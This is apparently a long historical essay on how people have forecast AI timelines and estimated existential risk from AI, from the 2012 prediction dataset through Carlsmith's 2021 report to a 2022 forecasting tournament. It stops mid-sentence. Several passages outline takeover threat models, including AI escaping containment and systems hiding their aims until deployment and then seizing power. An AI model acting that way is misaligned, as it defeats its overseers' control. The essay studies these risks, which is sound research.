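By 2012 the Singularity Institute had made very few estimates of its own public, but it had begun to collect other people's. It paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI, and they found 257, going back to the 1950s. Over the next few years researchers used this collection, and a new survey, to study how well people forecast AI. Others in the same circle worked out reasons for keeping some knowledge private. In 2019 a former MIRI researcher complained that secrecy was protecting short timelines from criticism.

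### Ninety-five dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the collection. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Singularity Institute. Only 95 of the 257 predictions gave a date for human-level AI. The others were plans, conditional claims (such as that cheap human-level AI would cause mass unemployment) or general claims (such as that AI is impossible).

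Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. If someone dated only superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

The midpoint rule puts "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that people probably mean much the same by both. AI Impacts, a forecasting project where Katja Grace worked, removed duplicates and doubtful entries and added some missing ones, which left 65 predictions. It then reread each statement for the years in which the speaker implied that AI was less likely than not, or more likely than not. The medians were 2033 and 2037, compared with 2030 on Armstrong's method. The choice of rule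 therefore changed the median by at most seven years, though it could move a single prediction by decades.

The predicted dates disagreed so widely that most of them must be wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34% of the predictions they classed as expert gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, the most common range. A forecaster who picks such a date can claim that the work matters soon, and will probably have retired before anyone can show that the date was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also thought that 15 predictions that had already failed looked strikingly similar to the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed, which excluded most long forecasts from the failed group.

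### The mistake about experts

The best-known result was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated this result, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that it came from a misread spreadsheet.

The published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the column for predictions based on "expert authority" instead, which meant that an expert gave an intuition without reasons or a non-expert relied on experts. An AI researcher who offered a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared as both experts and non-experts.

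Sotala (2016), in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had released their data. In *AI timeline prediction data*, the announcement of that release, Armstrong had encouraged readers to make their own estimates from the original statements. After Grace's discovery he sorted the predictions again:

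| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In AI Impacts' version, the median date in predictions made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though there are only 13 people in one group and 16 in the other. AGI researchers may know something the others don't, or people who expect AI soon may be more likely to go into AGI research, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

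The study therefore doesn't support the popular claim that experts are no better than laypeople at predicting when AI will arrive. The corrected figures show that the two groups predicted different dates, but not which group was more accurate. Sotala thought there were still other reasons to distrust the experts' predictions: experts disagree with one another, many past predictions have failed, and the psychology of expertise suggests that predicting AI is a very hard skill to learn.

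### Dying just too late

Another popular claim is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Pattie Maes of MIT had collected public predictions of when people would copy their minds into computers. She reportedly found that the dates matched the years when the predictors would turn seventy, but nobody kept her data.

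Armstrong and Sotala estimated life expectancy for 55 predictions of human-level AI, and only 12 of the dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts instead measured the correlation between predictors' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI, which was −0.017, or practically zero. The correlation would be strongly negative if people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, because each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by about a year.

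This is evidence against the law as stated, but not against the looser claim that many people expect to live to see AI. Kelly's own small search supported only the looser claim. AI Impacts also noted that human-level AI would not in itself save anyone from dying, while uploading might, so Maes could have been right about the predictions she collected.

All six public predictions from before 1980 expected AI sooner than the collection's median wait of 30 years, which fits early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. A larger early survey was less optimistic, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. When the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists around 1972, the most common answer was that AI was more than fifty years away. AI Impacts found that people surveyed gave dates roughly a decade later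 than similar people did in public statements. People with something exciting to announce are probably more likely to make public predictions.

The collection also draws on a narrow range of sources. Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The second group overlaps with the people who published dates for the Singularity on the transhumanist lists, and those dates were hardly independent.

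### Why experience doesn't help

Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task, the problem is fairly predictable and they get feedback quickly. A researcher who predicted in 2012 that AI would arrive in 2040 would get no direct feedback for 28 years. Armstrong and Sotala could find only one clear advantage for AI forecasters, which was that people expect them to make some errors.

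Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight". People can estimate quite well how long a large amount of ordinary work will take, and even video game release dates are seldom wildly wrong. But mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture, because they don't know what idea the proof needs. Forecasters who derive AI from faster computers treat it as grind, so they should first show that no new insight is necessary. Armstrong and Sotala gave Bostrom's 1998 paper as an example of such a forecast, which is a little unfair, since he had at least guessed how long the software would take.

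Extrapolating a steady trend can give better forecasts than asking experts. In 1989, 43 participants in the World Computer Chess Championship predicted when a program would beat the human world champion. One gave the correct year, 1997, while 28 gave later years and one answered "never". Kurzweil came very close by extending the trend in chess programs' performance. MIRI described this example in a 2013 post on forecasting AI, but knew of no comparable measure of progress towards human-level AI.

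Someone who extends a trend also has to explain why it should continue. Armstrong and Sotala suggested imagining that history had gone slightly differently and checking whether the pattern would survive. Hanson's series of growth jumps did badly on this test, because industry could plausibly have started much earlier, or much later if Europe had lacked coal. Moore's law seemed to depend on little more than a market economy and the absence of a great disaster, so it did better. The result depends on one's view of history, though, and Hanson could reply that industry would have appeared somewhere else at about the same time.

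In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge five famous predictions by what a careful reader could have known at the time. By that standard, the founders of AI research, who met at Dartmouth College in 1956, looked far more reliable than Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the field from outside. But the founders turned out to be wildly wrong and Dreyfus was right about a good deal, so even a sensible method for choosing whom to trust can pick the wrong person.

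In MIRI's 2013 post, Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. These limits allow very different opinions, including a 69% chance of AI by 2043 and a 69% chance of no AI until after 2113. By 2016 he gave a 70% chance that AI would take between 10 and 120 years. This range is wide but explicit, and he had recommended explicit numbers in 2013 because forecasters can't learn from their mistakes without them.

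### The Müller and Bostrom survey

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed the audience of a conference on catastrophes. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller tried to reach a wider range of experts, and they published the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming no major disruption to science. They were also asked how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be if it existed.

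| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 13% | 18% |

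The dates are medians, and the percentages in the last two columns are averages. "Extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom added the two columns and reported a 31% chance that the development would be "bad" or "extremely bad", so quoting the 31% as a risk of extinction greatly overstates that risk. The 18% is a conditional risk estimate without a date. It also depends heavily on participants in the AGI conferences, who gave 42% of the replies and the highest figure. The average among the most-cited authors was 8%.

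A few high answers can pull an average far above what most people think. If two of the 29 most-cited authors had put the chance of catastrophe at 100% and the other 27 had put it at 1%, the average would also be about 8%, but the median would be 1%. Müller and Bostrom did not give the median for this question.

The dates are probably a little early. Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of the averages and medians, and 28 people (16.5%) gave that answer for the 90% date. People who thought such machines were unlikely, or that the whole idea was confused, may also have been less willing to reply. Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused to take part, calling the survey a "biased questionnaire" and "a waste of time".

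Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed silent too. They wrote again to 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. Their answers gave no sign that the experts who stayed silent expected later dates, but three are too few to be sure. The invitation also carried Bostrom's name and mentioned his coming book on superintelligence, which may have put off people who disliked the subject.

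Respondents did not generally expect a hard takeoff. Their median estimate was a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of high-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance within thirty years. Among the most-cited authors, the median for thirty years was 50%.

Müller and Bostrom described their aim as measuring opinion, not producing "well-founded predictions". They still thought the answers, which included an 8% chance of catastrophe, were reason enough to study the risks. Michie had also asked about the danger four decades earlier. About half of those who answered thought the risk of a "takeover" by intelligent machines was "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Because Michie's respondents chose words rather than percentages, we can't tell whether experts have become more worried since then. Later surveys of AI researchers made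 comparison easier by repeating the same numerical questions.

### A model without numbers

In 2010 a group from the LessWrong meetups started work on a fault tree for unfriendly AI. Barrett and Baum (2017) published a detailed one in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. A fault tree is a diagram with the accident at the top and the events that could cause it beneath. An AND gate means every event below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

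In Barrett and Baum's tree, a self-improving AI causes a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold:

- It is possible for a self-improving AI to become superintelligent.
- Somebody builds a seed AI that can do this.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nobody deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

The first three conditions give the AI control of the world, and the last three lead it to use that control badly. Each can have its own branches. For example, somebody could build a seed AI by copying a human brain or by designing something new, so an OR gate joins these routes.

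Barrett and Baum did not estimate probabilities, because they thought many were highly uncertain and would take much research to estimate rigorously. Readers could still use the structure to see which conditions a proposed safety measure would affect. For example, keeping an AI disconnected from the world helps contain it but does not affect its goals, while a review board might stop somebody from building it. Readers could also find the exact step at which two experts disagree.

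To turn the tree into a risk estimate, one multiplies the six probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. If all six are 50%, the risk is

0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%,

and if all six are 90%, it is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

Someone who forgets the assumption and estimates each condition separately may get the wrong answer, because the conditions affect one another. An AI clever enough to escape containment is probably also hard to deter. Barrett and Baum noted that building the seed AI earlier might make its takeoff slower and containment easier, but would leave less time to work out how to give it safe goals. The tree also covers only one kind of disaster, so even perfect estimates would not give the total risk from AI.

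Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy then put numbers into the model in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), using a continuing dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel. The two disagreed about whether people could give an AI values they would consider desirable, and whether an AI might develop such values by itself. Baum and colleagues found that the risk estimate could change greatly depending on which expert they chose. Goertzel had predicted this in 2010, when he wrote that a formal argument would probably give a very broad range of probabilities.

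Finding the step people disagree about doesn't always resolve the disagreement. Muehlhauser recalled conversations about timelines in which he seemed to change someone's mind about one part of their model, but their overall date rarely moved. He suspected that their date had never depended on the parts, and that the same might be true of his own forecasts.

### One in a million

In 2015 the Global Priorities Project put a calculator online that let people enter their own numbers and see how worried they should be about AI. The menu for the chance of dangerous superintelligences within a century ran from 90% down to 0.01%, and some people were annoyed that they could not go lower. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less".

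The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered them on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In experiments with true-or-false trivia questions, people who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million are wrong about 5% of the time, fifty thousand times as often as they claim. Someone who is right to claim that much certainty would make about one mistake in a million predictions about the next century of technology, which would fill some 27 books the length of *War and Peace* at 25 predictions to a page.

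Some tiny probabilities are reasonable, such as lottery odds, but only if the model behind them is right. Alexander described investment bankers who, just before the financial crisis, put the chance of their trading strategy missing its targets in a given year at one in 10¹³⁵. It missed them in the crisis. The chance that their model was wrong was far larger than the chance of failure it gave. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had made the same point about the collider in 2008.

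Alexander also tested the figure by looking for ways it could be too low. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people will use genetic engineering to produce large numbers of geniuses this century, and a 1% chance that these geniuses will then build AI. This route alone gives

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000,

which is a hundred times the objector's figure. To keep "one in a million", the objector must be nearly certain that this route and every other one will fail, including those he has never considered.

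This is a good argument against "one in a million", but it gives little support to any particular higher number. Trivia questions are often written to mislead, so error rates on them don't carry over directly to AI. A person can also accept the argument, raise their estimate to 0.1%, and still think other problems are more urgent.

For a better starting point, Alexander used Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors. He took a 70% chance of AI within a century, a 50% chance of superintelligence if it arrives, and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, and got about 4%. But respondents had given that last figure on the assumption of high-level machine intelligence, not superintelligence, so he should have left out the 50%. With the survey's actual average of 8%, the result is

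0.7 × 0.08 = 0.056, or about 6%,

for a catastrophe at any time after AI arrives. The correction is small compared with the distance between either answer and one in a million.

The objectors still had a reasonable complaint about the calculator. With about 7 billion people alive, a 0.01% risk of extinction amounts to 700,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million risk to 7,000. A calculator meant for people's own estimates should let them enter numbers its designers think foolish, perhaps with a warning.

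### Information hazards

People who had an estimate of AI risk might still have reasons not to share it. In his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, Bostrom classified the ways true information can do harm. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. A general idea can also be dangerous, as when physicists realised that nuclear fission might make a bomb. Drawing attention to an idea can do harm even if the idea is already public.

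A forecast can contain more than one of these. A date alone doesn't help a rival laboratory build AI, though it may persuade the laboratory's backers to spend more. The reasons for the date may be more dangerous. If a researcher expects AI within ten years because of a particular technique, she has to name that technique to explain her forecast. She could publish the date and keep the reasons private, but then readers couldn't check them.

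Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. Ignorance also does harm, and he did not conclude that people should generally keep secrets. He suggested that the strongest reason for near-complete openness might itself be an information hazard, namely that every convenient exception weakens the habit of telling the truth.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gave a different reason for not naming a date. It began with a 1960s experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that the main use of a fire alarm is to let people leave without looking foolish, since most people can already see the smoke.

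He expected no such signal for AGI. However impressive the next system was, respectable people could say that it was not the real thing and that AGI was still decades away. He gave examples of experts who misjudged inventions they would soon make. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one three years later.

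People remember these examples because the experts were embarrassingly wrong. People rarely tell stories about the many inventors who expected success in fifty years and died without achieving it. The examples therefore show that a breakthrough can be close when experts think it is distant, but not how often this happens.

Yudkowsky made a better case with a question he had put to a conference panel that was confident AGI was far away. He asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were very sure AI could not do within two years. They hesitated before anyone answered. People who can't say what AI will be unable to do in two years have little reason to be certain about what it will be unable to do in thirty.

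Yudkowsky argued that the evidence would probably look much the same five years before AGI as fifty years before it, though he was careful not to claim that AGI was near. If so, nobody can honestly give a narrow range of dates, but it is still possible to give a wide one, as Muehlhauser had done.

### What MIRI stopped publishing

In November 2018 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because publication would help safety. Soares feared that some of the work might help others build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. He also believed researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask at every step whether an idea was safe to publish.

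The policy covered research results. There is no good evidence that MIRI applied it to timelines or probabilities of catastrophe, and MIRI had been reluctant to publish risk estimates long before 2018. But the policy could affect forecasts indirectly. If someone at MIRI expected AI sooner because of an unpublished result, outsiders could hear the forecast without being able to examine the evidence for it.

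### Jessica Taylor's accusation

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, attacked this kind of forecast in a July 2019 essay, *The AI Timelines Scam*. She described an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years and kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them would help people build AGI even sooner. One of her colleagues had admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove.

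Taylor argued that people had strong incentives to predict AGI soon, because near dates bring in money and attention, and that people with doubts had reasons to keep quiet. In her view, secrecy made this worse because critics could not do what they usually do, which is find the weak step in the argument. She presented this as her opinion and said her evidence was suggestive, not conclusive.

Some readers disliked the word "scam" because it suggests deliberate fraud, and the forecasters might sincerely believe in their dates, even if money and attention had helped to persuade them. A defender could also point out that an honest group whose reasons were too dangerous to publish would behave exactly as Taylor described. But if honest and dishonest groups would both claim to have secret reasons, the claim is no evidence for either, and a listener who gave AGI within twenty years a 20% chance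 before hearing it should still give it 20% afterwards.

The work on past predictions supports part of Taylor's case. AI Impacts had found that people who volunteer predictions in public give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, as one would expect if exciting forecasts bring rewards. But the surveys show that short timelines did not depend on secrets. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey mostly had no connection to MIRI, and their median answer gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050.

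A group whose reasons are too dangerous to publish could still earn trust. It could state its dates as probabilities and use the same private reasons to predict what AI systems will do in the next year or two. If those short-term forecasts were consistently better than other people's, outsiders would have grounds to take its long-term ones seriously without learning anything that might help them build an AI.

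## 2020 to 2022: risk estimates become common

In 2019 Jessica Taylor complained that people were keeping the reasons for their AI forecasts secret. Over the next three years several researchers published a probability of catastrophe, and one of them gave a separate figure for every step of his argument. Others collected these estimates, surveyed their colleagues for new ones, or ran a tournament in which forecasters tried to persuade one another. By 2022 Yudkowsky was nearly certain that AI would kill everyone, but he still refused to predict when it would happen.

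### Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord, who had written the 2008 paper on the collider with Hillerbrand and Sandberg, published *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, in 2020. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in six. More than half of that came from "unaligned AI", meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours. Aird (2020) lists his estimates in a database:

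| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ord's estimates cover any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, not only extinction. He asked readers not to take the numbers as precise or completely objective, because he meant them "to show the right order of magnitude". He also saw drawbacks in leaving such risks vague. Someone could fairly call both nuclear war and an asteroid "unlikely" to destroy humanity's future, but Ord thought nuclear war was a thousand times more likely to do so.

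Rough estimates are good enough for some comparisons but not others. If Ord was wrong by a factor of ten about either AI or nuclear war, AI would still be at least as great a danger. But an error of a factor of three would be enough to make engineered pandemics as great a danger as AI, so a donor choosing between those two would need more accurate estimates.

### Collecting and criticising the estimates

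Michael Aird made his database in connection with his work for the research group Convergence Analysis. In the version of 20 May 2020, the estimates for AI range from 0.05% to 50%. The lowest came from James Fodor and covered only one route to catastrophe. Fodor published it mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord, and he warned readers not to take it very seriously. The highest came from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, gave about 5% for one kind of failure and seems to have raised it to about 9% within the year.

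Some people in the database had little confidence in their own estimates. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated that failure to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. He called this "kind of a random number" and said he would give different numbers if asked again. Armstrong told an interviewer in 2014 that humanity's chance of not surviving AI was a third, then raised it to a half for a truly superintelligent AI.

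Aird warned that the estimates were probably not very independent, since many of the people who made them had seen one another's figures or talked at length. He found it hard to tell exactly what some of them were estimating. He also directed users to a list of possible downsides of explicit probabilities. His own database illustrates one of them, which is that people repeat a number more readily than the conditions attached to it. Aird thought an earlier review was wrong to say that the 2008 Oxford survey set no time limit, since its questions covered the years before 2100.

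The earlier review was by Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, who examined 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. They graded the methods behind the claims on four things:

- how well a method uses the available evidence
- how well it handles uncertainty
- whether a small research group can apply it
- whether its results help people who make decisions

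No method came out best on all four criteria. Records of past events can give a yearly rate for asteroid impacts or volcanic eruptions, but not for AI catastrophes. Purely philosophical arguments, such as the attempt to infer humanity's future from our place in its history, are easy to apply but did very badly on the other three criteria. Beard and colleagues still thought these arguments might help people choose a starting probability, which matters more when there is little evidence to revise it.

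An estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain of events can depend heavily on who supplies the inputs, even though the method looks rigorous. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. An estimator's wish to seem reasonable can also affect the inputs. Beard and colleagues noticed that Martin Hellman, who estimated the risk of nuclear war in a similar way, had openly chosen his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist".

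They wanted researchers to use structured expert elicitation more, especially the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They complained that people in the field often repeated poorly made estimates when better ones existed. By that standard, a remark about AI risk in an interview would count for less than a careful survey, though even a careful survey leaves a great deal of doubt if the people surveyed don't know the answer.

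In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built the field on transhumanist, utilitarian and longtermist assumptions (longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future). They wanted many more people to help decide which risks to study and how. Better ways of asking experts for estimates would not meet this objection, because somebody must first choose the experts and define the catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 estimate of 25%, for example, depended on his own broad definition of catastrophe.

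### Carlsmith's six premises

In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed estimate of the period. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) considered one kind of disaster, in which AI systems take power from humans and keep it. He focused on systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. He called them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

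He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
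| 4. Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure was his own forecast of AI progress, informed by other work at Open Philanthropy. For the second, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful in many jobs, but saw a 20% chance that collections of specialised systems would do those jobs just as well.

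He found the third premise the hardest to think about. Developers usually train a system by rewarding behaviour they can measure, which doesn't give them direct control over its goals. A system might also hide its aims until people put it to use. But a system only has to behave safely in the situations it actually meets. Training strongly against any visible attempt to gain power might help a lot, and tests might expose many of the remaining failures.

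He thought that if safe systems were much harder to build, somebody would probably use an unsafe one. There would be many developers, some of them careless, and the careful ones would be under pressure to keep up. He put the chance of a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, at 65%. He didn't put it higher because he expected smaller accidents to give people some warning. He gave the fifth premise only 40%, because it is a large step from that much damage to the defeat of the whole human race. He had thought least about the sixth premise.

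The separate figures show where he thought the danger lay. If APS systems become feasible by 2070, his remaining numbers give about an 8% chance of catastrophe. If the second and third premises are true as well, the chance rises to

0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.25, or 25%.

So if Carlsmith had learned that safe systems were very hard to build, he could have found the risk alarming without changing his mind about timelines.

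Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises, and he did not count people's misuse of AI. He gave numbers because he thought they communicated his guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" and made disagreement more productive. He called the numbers unstable and said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He was also generally skeptical of visions of the future as specific as this one, and he noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about AI.

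In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen from 5% to more than 10%. His argument was still in use in 2023. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, published that year, includes a table that matches its own claims to his premises, with "the not-too-distant future" in place of 2070.

### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Critics suspected an error here that Yudkowsky called the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to call anything 99% likely, so each extra premise tends to lower the final estimate, even if it adds no real obstacle. They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have turned out true, so they underrate the later ones. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

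Small errors of this kind add up. If Carlsmith had set each of his first five figures ten percentage points too low, the corrected product would be

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.12, or 12%,

more than twice his answer. But if they were all ten points too high, it would be under 2%.

Carlsmith discussed the problem in the report. He answered that stating the conclusion in one step can hide that it depends on several things, and that some events do require many conditions. As a check, he tried a version with three premises. He gave 65% to the feasibility of APS systems, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the resulting systems causing a catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to the original. He admitted that this was a weak check because he already knew the answer he had reached with six premises.

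Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought the 5% estimate was far too low. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he pointed out that it meant being about 95% confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070. He thought the world looked like one in which the disaster was on its way. If so, he argued, somebody who studied the question carefully should not end up 94% confident of the opposite, and if they did, their method was probably flawed.

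Carlsmith replied with the case of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Even if Bob is about to be right, a sensible person should give his next prediction a low probability. A good method can therefore give a low probability to something that later happens. Carlsmith also asked for examples of catastrophes that his premises did not cover, and doubted that these made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% estimate would become 10%.

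Other participants disagreed about whether the method was any good. One could not think of a case where Bostrom had assigned probabilities to a six-step argument, and thought his best work came from examining a single claim from every side. Another said that good forecasters often split questions up because people tend to overestimate the chance that a suggestive beginning will lead to something dramatic, but that forecasters usually use fewer parts.

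*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objected to the choice of outcome. Carlsmith had asked what must go wrong for humanity to suffer a catastrophe. One could instead ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and then survival becomes the outcome that requires many steps. Yudkowsky's 2006 warnings about detailed stories had run into the same difficulty, and Karnofsky and Tallinn had failed to resolve it in 2011.

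The estimates at least helped show where people disagreed. Bensinger put the chance of catastrophe above 95%, assuming that the first AI systems able to match top scientists in two unrelated fields were as hard to understand as the language model GPT-3, and that nothing had already overturned the world order. Carlsmith's corresponding figure, assuming APS systems were feasible, was about 8%. The conditions aren't identical, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it, and it doesn't come from different views about when such systems would arrive. They disagreed about how hard it would be to make the systems safe and whether people could recover from failures.

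### Bensinger's survey

Bensinger suspected that public estimates were lower than people's real ones. He described a pattern in which someone privately thinks the risk is 25% or 70%, worries about looking like a crackpot, and finds reasons to publish a number between 1% and 10%. He had also claimed that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five organisations thought there was more than a 10% chance that unsolved safety problems would drastically reduce the future's value. When another participant offered to bet against this claim, Bensinger decided to ask the researchers.

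In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They came from MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and a research centre at Berkeley, though many gave no affiliation. He also approached DeepMind, but nobody named it as their employer. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been

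- because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety (median 20%, mean about 30%)
- because AI systems did not do what the people using them intended (median 30%, mean about 40%).

Bensinger had overestimated his colleagues' pessimism. Of the 19 people his original claim covered, 11 gave more than 10% on the first question, or 58% rather than 80%. The medians were still much higher than most published estimates, including Ord's and Carlsmith's, partly because the questions had no time limit and because "drastically less" can describe a future that is very good but could have been far better.

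The choice of respondents probably matters more. The five who named MIRI as their affiliation gave a mean of 80% on the second question, but leaving out both them and the people without an affiliation lowers the median only from 30% to 26%. The 73 people who didn't answer could make a larger difference. If all of them had said 5%, the median for the whole group would also be 5%. Bensinger noted that people's opinions might have affected whether they replied, and that some knew he was worried about AI.

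Another survey at about the same time reached 75 people in a wider set of organisations. Their median estimate was 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, and 5% for one in the next fifty years. These estimates were lower than those in Bensinger's survey, even though the definition included the misuse of AI. One reason may be that only one respondent named MIRI as their affiliation. Another may be that the form offered fourteen choices below 10% and only two above 90%, and an undecided person could have taken this to mean that low answers were normal.

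Several people gave evidence of the reluctance Bensinger had described. One admitted giving unusually low probabilities for early AI when talking to people a high figure might put off, and noticed it only afterwards. The same person had felt odd putting 65% in a survey where respected colleagues would probably put 10%. But fear of embarrassment can't fully explain the low estimates, because earlier anonymous surveys, in which nobody risked looking foolish, had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's.

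### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most of these respondents had chosen to work on AI risk, so they were well informed but also likely to think it was high. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with a different mix of people. About half of the 169 forecasters were experts on various risks. The rest were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mainly on political and economic questions a year or so ahead.

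The participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally looked at another team's reasoning. They could change their forecasts as they went. The institute gave prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that helped other people.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it used reciprocal scoring for the long-term questions. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored well if these predictions were close. The idea is that the safest way to predict a careful group's considered opinion is to think carefully about the question. But a participant might also score well just by knowing the group.

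Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reported these medians:

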